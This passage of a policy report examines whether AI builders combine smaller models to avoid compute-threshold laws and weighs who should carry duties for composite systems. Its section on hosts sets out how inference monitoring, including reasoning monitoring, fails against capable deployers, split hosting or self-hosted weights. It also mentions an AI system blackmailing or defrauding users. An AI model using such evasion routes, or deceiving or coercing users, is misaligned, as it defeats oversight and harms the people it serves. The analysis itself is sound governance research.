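Premise 4, that builders combine models because of the rules, is therefore mainly about companies that could train a very large model but choose not to. Rules can still affect other builders indirectly, for example if a developer raises its prices to cover compliance or a government restricts access to a model.

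### Three kinds of avoidance

A builder can end up with a composite outside the rules deliberately, partly because of the rules, or by accident, depending on what the builder would have done if the rules hadn't existed.

| Kind | Without the rules, the builder would have | Evidence that would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberate avoidance | Trained a larger model | Internal messages or legal advice that recommend the design because it stays below a threshold |
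| Choice partly shaped by rules | Perhaps chosen differently | Different designs in places with different laws, a change soon after a law takes effect, or builders who name regulation among their reasons |
| Accident | Built the same thing | The same design before the law or outside its reach, or savings large enough to explain it |

Compute totals alone are weak evidence that builders are avoiding the rules. Many models just below 10^25 FLOP and few just above would suggest avoidance, but outsiders usually have to estimate the totals and could easily put a model on the wrong side. A firm might also stop just below the threshold for unrelated reasons. The test case's largest model has used 9 × 10^24 FLOP, and the firm might have stopped there because of the law or because it had spent its $700,000 fine-tuning budget.

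### The reasons builders give

*Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) has the most direct evidence on why teams combine models. In its survey, 59% of deployed agents used more than one model, though that figure covers only 22 systems. The researchers also interviewed 20 teams, half of which combined models. Some sent simple subtasks to a smaller model to save money. Others needed models for different kinds of material, such as a speech model alongside a language model, or a chemistry model alongside a general one. At least one team kept an old model running next to its replacement because the upgrade would have broken an agent built around the old model's behaviour.

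None of these reasons is an AI law. Regulation did affect some other choices, since 17% of practitioners ranked compliance as their top priority (38% chose technical performance), and rules against sharing sensitive data were one reason for using open models. Those rules don't concern training compute, however.

Price differences between models are large enough to explain much of the routing without regulation. *HyDRA* (2026), which proposes a router, puts the price of frontier reasoning models at 10 to 50 times that of light ones. *Brick* (2026) describes a router meant to find the cheapest model that will answer correctly. In Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026), Mozilla's chief technology officer compares using a frontier model for everyday work to taking a Ferrari to the supermarket.

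Speed is also important to many users. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) found that 77.1% of the default routing settings it observed favoured performance over the lowest price. These settings belong to users of hosted open-weight models, which several companies may offer at similar prices but different speeds, so the figure is better evidence of how users choose a host than of how they choose a model.

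Privacy and independence are reasons to choose open-weight models in particular. A researcher quoted by MIT Sloan points out that a firm can run one on its own servers, so its data never leaves them. The firm can also keep using a downloaded model if the developer later changes its terms. Builders had another reason to want a model that nobody could withdraw after the US government cut off public access to Anthropic's Fable in June 2026. A congressional aide quoted by Slashdot described companies' alternative to cheap Chinese models as "expensive or restricted U.S. models". A firm that switched because of such restrictions would be responding to government action, but not to a compute threshold.

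### Whether combining has become more common

If the laws were pushing builders towards composites, multi-model products should have become more common as the laws took effect. The best available figures come from OpenRouter, a service that gives customers access to hundreds of models through one interface. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) describes a "multi-model stack" that developers increasingly favour, and reports that open-weight models had reached about a third of use by late 2025. Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues work for OpenRouter and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, and OpenRouter benefits when customers want many models.

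Later data from the same service are less clear. In *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure*, Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski (2026) report that the average account used more than five models and that 70% of accounts used at least two providers. But the share of applications that used two or more models fell from 38.3% in early 2025 to 35.8% in April 2026, and the typical application sent all its work to one model. Customers evidently try many models, but most of their applications don't combine them, at least through OpenRouter.

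The EU's duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025 and California's law took effect in January 2026, both within this period, but there was no visible rise in multi-model applications. This is only weak evidence against premise 4, because OpenRouter handles about 2% of global use, an application may call other models outside OpenRouter, and a few large developers could change their plans without affecting the average.

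### American companies and Chinese models

Over seven months, the House Homeland Security and China Select Committees (2026) examined how Airbnb, the delivery company DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, use Chinese open-weight models. In their November 2026 report, the committees' main finding on motives is that companies use these models for their low cost, customisation and near-frontier performance. The committees add that no American open-weight model competes at the same price and performance.

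According to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), Airbnb runs modified versions of Alibaba's Qwen for an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day. DoorDash had deployed 25 Chinese model families that each cost at least $5,000 to run. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that DoorDash could replace most of them almost immediately but would need up to six months to replace one it had built into a larger system. Open weights therefore protect a builder from losing access to a model, but the builder may still depend on it.

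The two Republican chairmen of the House Homeland Security and China Select Committees want to keep Chinese models out of sensitive uses. They were not investigating compute thresholds, so the companies might have had other motives that nobody asked about. Airbnb's explanation does seem sincere, though, because it came before the inquiry. The committees' April letter cited an October 2025 news report in which Airbnb's chief executive called Qwen "fast and cheap".

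Most of this evidence concerns why firms choose open-weight models, rather than why they combine several. But it does show how a firm could move a product outside the rules without intending to. Fortune's *Chinese open source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses* (2026) reports that Thomson Reuters adapted a Qwen model to do document review that had previously run on Claude. The company's chief technology officer said that a specialised open model can do capable work at lower cost. If that Qwen model took less than 10^25 FLOP to train, Thomson Reuters probably switched from a model whose provider has systemic-risk duties in the EU to one whose provider has none. Saving money is enough to explain the switch.

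### How many agents already contain a regulated model

Premise 4 is less worrying because builders still seem to rely on large models. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented 30 widely used agents, nearly all of which relied on the GPT, Claude or Gemini families. Nine let users choose among providers. In *Measuring Agents in Production*, 17 of the 20 interviewed teams used closed models, and ten of those teams named models that were among the best at the time.

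All three families include smaller models, so a family name doesn't show whether a model is above a threshold. The leading members are very probably above the EU's 10^25 FLOP. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) cites a count of 30 models at or above that level. *SB 53 FAQs* names only OpenAI and xAI as publicly known to have trained models above the American threshold at the time. So most of the 30 agents probably contained a model that the EU presumes to have systemic risk, but far fewer can be shown to have contained a frontier model as the three states define it.

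The index stops at the end of 2025 and includes only prominent, general-purpose products, so it would miss a small firm's composite or one built for a company's own staff. The mix of models in use may also be changing. By April 2026, open-weight models handled 48% of the tokens on OpenRouter but received only 15% of the spending there, according to Borri and colleagues.

### What avoidance would save

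The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Cost Analysis* (2023) estimated that the duties on general-purpose models would cost 0.07% to 1.34% of the total investment in a model trained with between 10^24 and 10^26 FLOP. For a $100 million project, that is between $70,000 and $1.34 million.

Suppose a company with $500 million in annual revenue could avoid this cost by selling a composite of smaller models instead. If the composite was slightly worse and sales fell by 1%, the company would lose $5 million a year in revenue, nearly four times the higher estimate. If the composite was just as good and cheaper, the company would have reason to build it anyway. On these figures, the rules would change the decision only when the two designs were almost equally profitable.

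The estimate could be far too low. It dates from before the final Act, and The Future Society used it to argue for stricter duties. AEI's *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* calls AI compliance estimates in general "notoriously unreliable". Delay could also cost a company more than the paperwork does. The EU and the three states don't require approval before release, but if safety testing caused a one-month delay to a product that earns $60 million a year, the company would lose about $5 million in sales.

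Other estimates are much higher. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) cites estimates of up to €400,000 for compliance and 17% on top of development costs, and argues that such costs give firms a reason to follow the letter of the AI Act while avoiding its purpose. *How to Comply With the EU’s AI Act* reports a German government estimate that compliance for a high-risk system costs about $600,000 initially and $100,000 a year after that. But high-risk duties depend on what a product is for, so a firm can't escape them by replacing one large model with several small ones.

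The incentive to combine models is probably strongest for mid-sized developers near the EU threshold, which have less revenue to cover the fixed costs of compliance. Clark (2024), in *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?*, predicted that this threshold would cover many more companies than regulators expected, and guessed that a model from the French developer Mistral was already above it. A training run large enough to be covered by the American state laws costs tens of millions of dollars, and a developer that can spend that much can presumably afford to write a transparency report.

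### The lack of documented cases

There appears to be no public record of a developer designing a model or a composite to stay below an AI compute threshold. Lawyers and researchers have described how a developer could do this. Fenwick's *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute*, for example, suggests that distillation might keep a model below the EU threshold, but it doesn't name anyone who has used it that way.

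Builders do pay attention to a related limit, the EU's one-third threshold for fine-tuning compute. humanxai (2026) describes an Amazon toolkit that measures this compute and can warn a team before it reaches the threshold. The team could then stop early or prepare its documents in time. Few teams were likely to need the warning for the most serious duties, which apply to models with systemic risk. Pinsent Masons reported that when the AI Office proposed the threshold, it assumed nobody had yet modified a model heavily enough to take on those duties. The companies that excluded high-risk uses from their chatbot platforms come closer to designing around the AI Act, but they were avoiding rules based on a system's intended purpose, not on compute.

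Technology companies can design around a numerical limit when enough money is at stake. Nvidia did so with the A800 and H800 chips it sold in China, a very large market where it would otherwise have lost sales of its most advanced chips. A developer can still sell a model that crosses an AI training threshold, so it has much less reason than Nvidia had to redesign its product.

The lack of cases makes widespread, open avoidance unlikely, because competitors and journalists would probably have noticed it. It is weak evidence about whether a few companies have quietly chosen to combine models to avoid the rules. The laws are also very new. The European Commission gained its main enforcement powers over general-purpose models only in August 2026, and New York's law hasn't taken effect yet. Developers planned many of today's products before they knew what their duties would be.

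A company that successfully avoided the rules would also leave little evidence of it. Staying below a threshold breaks no law, so there would be nothing to prosecute, and California's special whistleblower protections cover only employees of frontier developers. Outsiders often can't tell what a product contains, and finding out why the company chose those components would be harder still. For example, Anysphere built Cursor's main model, Composer 2, on a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. According to IANS, the public learned this only after an independent developer identified the underlying model.

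## Who would carry the duty for an assembled system

If lawmakers want someone to test and monitor a composite, they have to decide who. The candidates are the makers of its models, the assembler who joins them into a product, the host whose computers run them, the customer who uses the result, and the large AI company treated as a whole. In the test case, these are mostly different parties, and only the assembler can see how all the parts fit together.

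### The maker of a component

Most rules for powerful models already put the duty on the company that trained the model, which Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025) call the upstream developer in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*. One option they discuss is to make upstream developers responsible for reducing the risks from later changes to their models, for example by adding safeguards or limiting what customers can modify. They expect such rules to be necessary and note that upstream developers generally have the resources to comply.

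An upstream developer knows how it trained the model and what it found in testing. How much it can control afterwards depends on how it releases the model. In variant B, the closed model's developer can watch customers' requests for signs of an attack, close the firm's account, and refuse to let customers fine-tune the model. The developers of the open-weight models in the original test case can test them before release, but they can't change the copies the firm has downloaded.

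Even the closed model's developer sees only the requests that the firm's router sends to it, so it could miss risks that arise from combining models. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) gives an example. A developer has a very capable agent with no secret knowledge of how to make biological weapons, and a much weaker model that has such knowledge. Using the two together could create a serious risk that neither poses alone. Here, one company owns both models and can test them together. If two companies owned them, each would need the other's help to run that test.

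Williams and colleagues warn that a regulator with power only over upstream developers may be unable to step in when safeguards fail, and that such rules may lead developers to restrict their customers too much. Still, a safeguard in a popular closed model protects thousands of products at once, which no assembler could do, so upstream duties are worthwhile for variant B. For the original test case, lawmakers would have to extend these duties to models below the compute thresholds, and the duties would lose most of their effect once the developers published the weights.

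### The assembler

Williams and colleagues define a downstream developer as anyone who modifies another party's foundation model by fine-tuning it, adding a scaffold or using other techniques. The firm in the test case both fine-tunes a model and adds a scaffold. The definition excludes anyone who uses a model as it is for a specific purpose, so it is less clear whether it would cover a firm that only puts a router in front of unmodified models.

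One suggestion is that downstream developers could be required to test a modified model for new dangerous capabilities and to report risks and incidents. For a composite, the tests would need to cover the whole assembled system. This duty would apply to both versions of the test case, whatever their compute totals. Chinese rules already make whoever assembles a public service responsible for it, though mainly for its content.

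The assembler chooses the tools, writes the instructions and knows who its customers are. It can remove the code-execution tool, restrict what the tool can reach, or refuse to sell to someone suspicious. But it may know little about the models, and Williams and colleagues worry that this could prevent downstream developers from identifying risks. The assembler can test whether its product can break into a practice network without knowing anything about the training data, but it would find it much harder to discover that one of the models behaves badly in rare circumstances.

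A bigger difficulty is the number of assemblers. These downstream developers range from individuals to large corporations and work all over the world. Williams and colleagues expect their number to grow. They therefore recommend voluntary guidance for everyone, requirements for upstream developers, and direct duties only for downstream developers who could still raise risks to an unacceptable level.

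This order makes sense when the upstream model is powerful and its developer is well funded. It suits the original test case less well, because upstream requirements may do little there. The argument for regulating the assembler directly is therefore stronger for composites of open-weight models than for products built on one closed model.

Williams and colleagues also discuss clarifying how tort law, under which people can sue for harm, applies to downstream developers. This would avoid a new regulatory regime, but a small firm can't pay for a large disaster. If the test case's product contributed to $1 billion of damage, full compensation would cost the firm 50 years of revenue. The prospect of bankruptcy might make its owners careful, but only slightly more careful than if the possible damage were $50 million.

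### The host

A host is a company, such as a cloud provider, whose computers run the models. *Beyond Training*, by Samar Ansari, describes a proposal that the US government should require cloud companies to check the identity of customers who develop advanced AI, much as banks check their customers to prevent money laundering. It also cites work that would have hosts keep records, verify what customers report and help enforce the rules. Ansari argues that hosts could in principle do the same for inference.

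Monitoring inference would be harder than monitoring training. A large training run usually involves one identifiable customer who rents many chips for a long time. Inference consists of a huge number of small requests, many sent by other software. Reading those requests would also intrude on users' privacy much more than keeping a record of training runs does.

Ansari rates 20 mechanisms for monitoring inference, verifying what is running and enforcing limits on it. One is monitoring the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. Fifteen rely on technology that commercial providers already use. The rating means only that a mechanism's technical basis exists, not that the mechanism is ready to work as regulation. A second person independently rated seven, agreed on five and was one step more pessimistic about the other two, so the count of fifteen may be slightly generous.

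The mechanisms look much weaker when someone is trying to defeat them. Ansari considers opponents with three levels of capability in four roles: the developer, the deployer, the end user, and whoever fine-tunes the model or builds a scaffold. The ratings hold only if the deployer cooperates and the user has low or medium capability. No mechanism is adequate against a highly capable state-level deployer. A government that runs models in its own data centre controls the machines, software and logs, so it could misreport which model it was running.

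The firm in the test case both deploys the product and fine-tunes one of its models. According to Ansari, fine-tuning can remove a model's internal enforcement mechanisms, but controls outside the model can survive. For instance, a cloud company could still close the firm's account.

Hosts also see different things depending on what they sell. A company that offers ready-to-use models can see the requests and answers, while one that rents out bare machines may know only who is paying, how many chips they use and for how long. If the firm ran each of its three general models with a different host, no host would see a whole task, and each might see only requests that looked harmless.

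#### Models with no outside host

Duties on hosts work worst when people run open-weight models on their own computers, because no outside company can check the user's identity, keep a record of requests or cut off access. Ansari treats this as a limitation of the ratings, which are based on evidence from four commercial vendors.

This gap is large because training a model takes far more hardware than running it. A recent AI chip might do about 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second during training. At that rate, training the test case's largest model would take about 2,500 chips for three months, and a cloud company would easily notice an order that size. If the model has 100 billion parameters stored at one byte each, its weights take up about 100 gigabytes. They would fit on a portable drive, and a single server with a few chips could run the model.

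A firm with thousands of customers will often rent computers instead of buying them, so duties on hosts could help a regulator find commercial composites and shut down the ones that break the rules. These duties would add little protection against someone who assembles a composite privately.

### The user

Lawmakers can instead regulate what people do with AI. The customer decides whether to act on the output and knows what it will be used for, which the assembler of a general product may not know. If a customer uses the test case to attack a power company, the attack is a crime regardless of which models were involved or how much compute they used.

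Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that rules on how AI is used are poorly suited to the dangers of the most advanced AI, because users can't usually see or fix a dangerous tendency that developed in training. They also point out that users are sometimes the likely victims, so it would make little sense to rely on users to prevent an AI system from blackmailing or defrauding them.

Ball and Ramakrishnan also think such rules can burden far more people than rules on models. Their main example is HB 1709, a Texas bill that lawmakers seriously considered until March 2025. It would have required developers, distributors and business users of AI to write risk plans and impact assessments for any AI decision that materially affected a person's access to jobs, loans and other important services. They argue that because the bill defined "decision" so broadly, an employer might have needed an assessment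 just to advertise a job on social media, where an algorithm determines who sees the ad. The employer in their example is a small business, which they say the bill exempted, but the argument applies equally to larger employers.

The Texas bill was about discrimination, so it doesn't prove that every rule on use would be so broad. A ban on using AI to break into computers wouldn't burden an ordinary employer. But such a ban only lets the authorities punish an attacker they can find, usually after the damage is done.

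It can also be difficult to find out what caused the damage. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents* argues that identifying the responsible AI is the fundamental problem, because agents will merge, split and dissolve very quickly. It draws a comparison with the invention of the corporation, which gave courts a registered name and a set of assets when many people acted together. The test case is easier because the firm already has a name and sells the product. A court would still need to know which model did what, and only the firm could record that for the whole product, so rules for users would work better if assemblers had to keep logs.

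### The large firm as a whole

Ball and Ramakrishnan want the main rules for frontier AI to apply to companies rather than to models or uses. Ball, who also wrote the Hyperdimensional essay against compute thresholds, worked on the proposal before joining the White House's science and technology office.

One sample law covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on developing or training advanced general AI models in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. It is only an illustration, and lawmakers could change the figure or count only spending on compute. An estimated five to ten American firms develop frontier AI.

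One argument for basing duties on a company's spending is that a model is a poor unit for regulation when developers join several models and add scaffolds. Hundreds of small models working in parallel may not be less dangerous than one large model just because each took less compute to train. Under a spending rule, that comparison wouldn't affect who has duties. The rule would cover both a company that spent $1.2 billion on one model and a company that spent $120 million on each of ten.

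A second reason is that products keep changing. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI with banking, where a procedural failure can make a safe product risky overnight. A drug usually doesn't become riskier because of something its manufacturer does after shipping it. A composite is more like a banking product than a drug, since its builder can keep changing it.

A model-based law has to specify which changes create a new model that needs a new report. Ball and Ramakrishnan propose that covered companies report at regular intervals on major new capabilities in their models and systems. Companies would also have to report between those dates if they made a major decision likely to add substantial capability or risk, including a decision to build an existing model into a new system. This would cover an important new composite from a frontier developer even if the developer hadn't trained a new model.

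#### What the spending rule misses

The firm in the test case would have no duties under the sample law. It spent about $700,000 on fine-tuning, less than a thousandth of the $1 billion trigger. In variant B, the rule would probably cover the closed model's developer, but that developer would report on its own systems, not the firm's.

A much larger assembler might be exempt too. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe their target as companies that develop powerful "models and systems", but their sample definition counts only work intended to develop or train models. A company that spent $2 billion on orchestrators, tools and access to other companies' models could argue that most of that spending didn't count. Lawmakers could fix this by adding spending on systems to the definition.

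Companies might also try to divide their spending among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already have ways to treat related companies as one, such as the common control tests in banking, and that evasion would be obvious among so few firms. This is convincing for subsidiaries, but it doesn't help with independent firms that each build on the others' published models, because no one controls them all.

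They take more seriously the objection that dangerous capabilities may spread to models well behind the frontier. If that happens, they say, regulating large firms would still be necessary but might not be enough, and they admit they have no very good answer for the remaining risks. Strict limits on possessing powerful models would threaten personal liberty and might fail without international cooperation. They do recommend investing heavily in making critical infrastructure harder to attack. That would help against a privately assembled composite, whoever had the legal duty.

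#### An industry body

An article in Lawfare describes another form of firm-based regulation, in which all frontier AI developers would have to follow a self-regulatory organisation's rules, which would have the force of law. Members could appeal first to a supervising agency and then to a federal court. The article reports that the executive branch is actively considering the idea. Critics fear that the industry would control the organisation or that its rules would be stifling. The article proposes addressing these concerns through careful design of how the organisation is run and supervised.

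Such a body might update its rules for composites faster than a legislature could. But if only frontier developers were members, the firm in the test case would fall outside it. Large developers could also use their influence to write rules that favored them over competing assemblers.

### The White House Accord

The United States already has a voluntary agreement addressed to companies. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, "super intelligence" being the administration's term for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that it asks companies training and deploying frontier models to set up four layers of control:

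- controls that monitor the capabilities and alignment of models in training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and that stop models from hacking or entering other systems in unintended ways
- an internal team that checks whether these controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent board committee that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems

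The last three concern how a company runs itself, much as Ball and Ramakrishnan recommend. But the controls that everyone is checking concern models, and Mascellino's account mentions no separate control for products that combine them. It doesn't mention a compute threshold either, so the Accord may leave the companies some freedom to decide which models count as frontier. A company could reasonably treat monitoring "in deployment" as including the tools and other models it connects. But an auditor who read the Accord narrowly could examine each model and never test the combination.

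Nvidia is an interesting signatory because it led the work on *ToolOrchestra*. The small orchestrator in that work is clearly not a frontier model, but a composite system that uses it can include one.

The Accord has no legal penalties. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) report in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that Trump called it "morally binding". They quote a passage that leaves open the possibility of turning the steps into law over time. They also report that the companies were already taking some of the steps or had promised to, and that several academics doubted self-policing would be enough.

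Two of the largest hosts, Microsoft and Amazon, did not sign the accord, although Satya Nadella and Jeff Bezos attended the lunch where the other companies agreed to it (Stan, 2026, *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*). Even if they had signed, the phrase "training and deploying" wouldn't clearly apply to a host that only ran other companies' models.

The original text had no timetable. The government's AI task force formally adopted its charter in October (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*) and agreed dates with the six companies in December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists those dates. By 31 December, each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a roadmap for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls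 and aim to hold a board committee meeting. The commitments are still voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

The minimum standards could therefore settle whether the Accord covers composites built by the signatories, by requiring tests of each important product with the tools and models that customers get. The Accord would still place no duty on the firm in the test case. In variant B, it would apply to the closed model's developer if that developer was one of the six.

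### The cost of covering every assembler

A law that gave full safety duties to everyone who assembles an AI system would cover the test case, but it would also cover a bakery whose chatbot looks up orders in a database. Because assembling a system costs little, such a law would lack the automatic exemption for smaller developers that CSET's *Regulating the AI Frontier* describes as an attraction of compute thresholds.

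Suppose 10,000 firms each sell one assembled product, 20 of the products are dangerous, and a full evaluation costs $200,000. Evaluating them all would cost $2 billion, or $100 million for each dangerous product found. Suppose instead that every firm first runs a $2,000 test that flags all the dangerous products and 2% of the harmless ones. The short tests would cost $20 million and full evaluations of the roughly 220 flagged products another $44 million, for a total of $64 million, or $3.2 million per dangerous product. These figures are invented. If the short test missed a quarter of the dangerous products, five would go undetected. But with so few dangerous products, most of the cost of a broad rule would fall on firms that posed little risk.

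Ball and Ramakrishnan add that if every new use of AI needs a formal assessment, senior managers may take over decisions about AI and their staff may experiment less, on top of the money spent on compliance. They cite the researcher Jeffrey Ding's argument that the economic benefits of a new technology often come from its spread through many businesses.

Lawmakers could make the duty narrower in several ways:

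| Who has the duty | Original test case | Variant B | Bakery's chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every assembler | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Assemblers whose product reaches a tested capability | Covered if it reaches the threshold | Covered if it reaches the threshold | Exempt |
| Assemblers with more than a million users | Exempt | Exempt | Exempt |
| Firms that spend over $1 billion a year on developing models | Exempt | Covers only the closed model's developer, if it spends enough | Exempt |

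A threshold based on the number of users would be easy to check and makes sense for some risks. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that a system used by hundreds of millions of people could do great damage if attackers manipulated it, even if it had no dangerous abilities of its own. But the number of users is a poor guide to whether one of them could carry out a serious attack. If the firm in the test case charged each customer $100 a month, its revenue of $20 million would come from only about 17,000 customers.

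A capability threshold is better suited to that risk. The Center for Data Innovation wants Congress to have the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation define frontier models by the capabilities that matter for the risks in question, and keep that definition up to date. The proposal covers models, so it would help with composites only if the definition also included systems.

Ball and Ramakrishnan object that a trigger based on dangerous properties gives developers a reason not to look for them. An assembler that never tests its product for hacking ability could honestly say it had found none. The objection is strong if the duty begins only when the firm finds something, but weaker if assemblers of products with several capable models and powerful tools must run a short, standard test that the regulator can repeat.

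For products on sale, that design seems the most promising of those in the table. It would test the product where its parts are combined, spare the bakery, and require a full evaluation only for products that do well on dangerous tasks. The makers of closed models could keep their own duties, since they can withdraw access and the assembler can't inspect the weights. A spending rule for the largest companies could supplement this design, mainly to cover what they build and use internally before any customer sees it.
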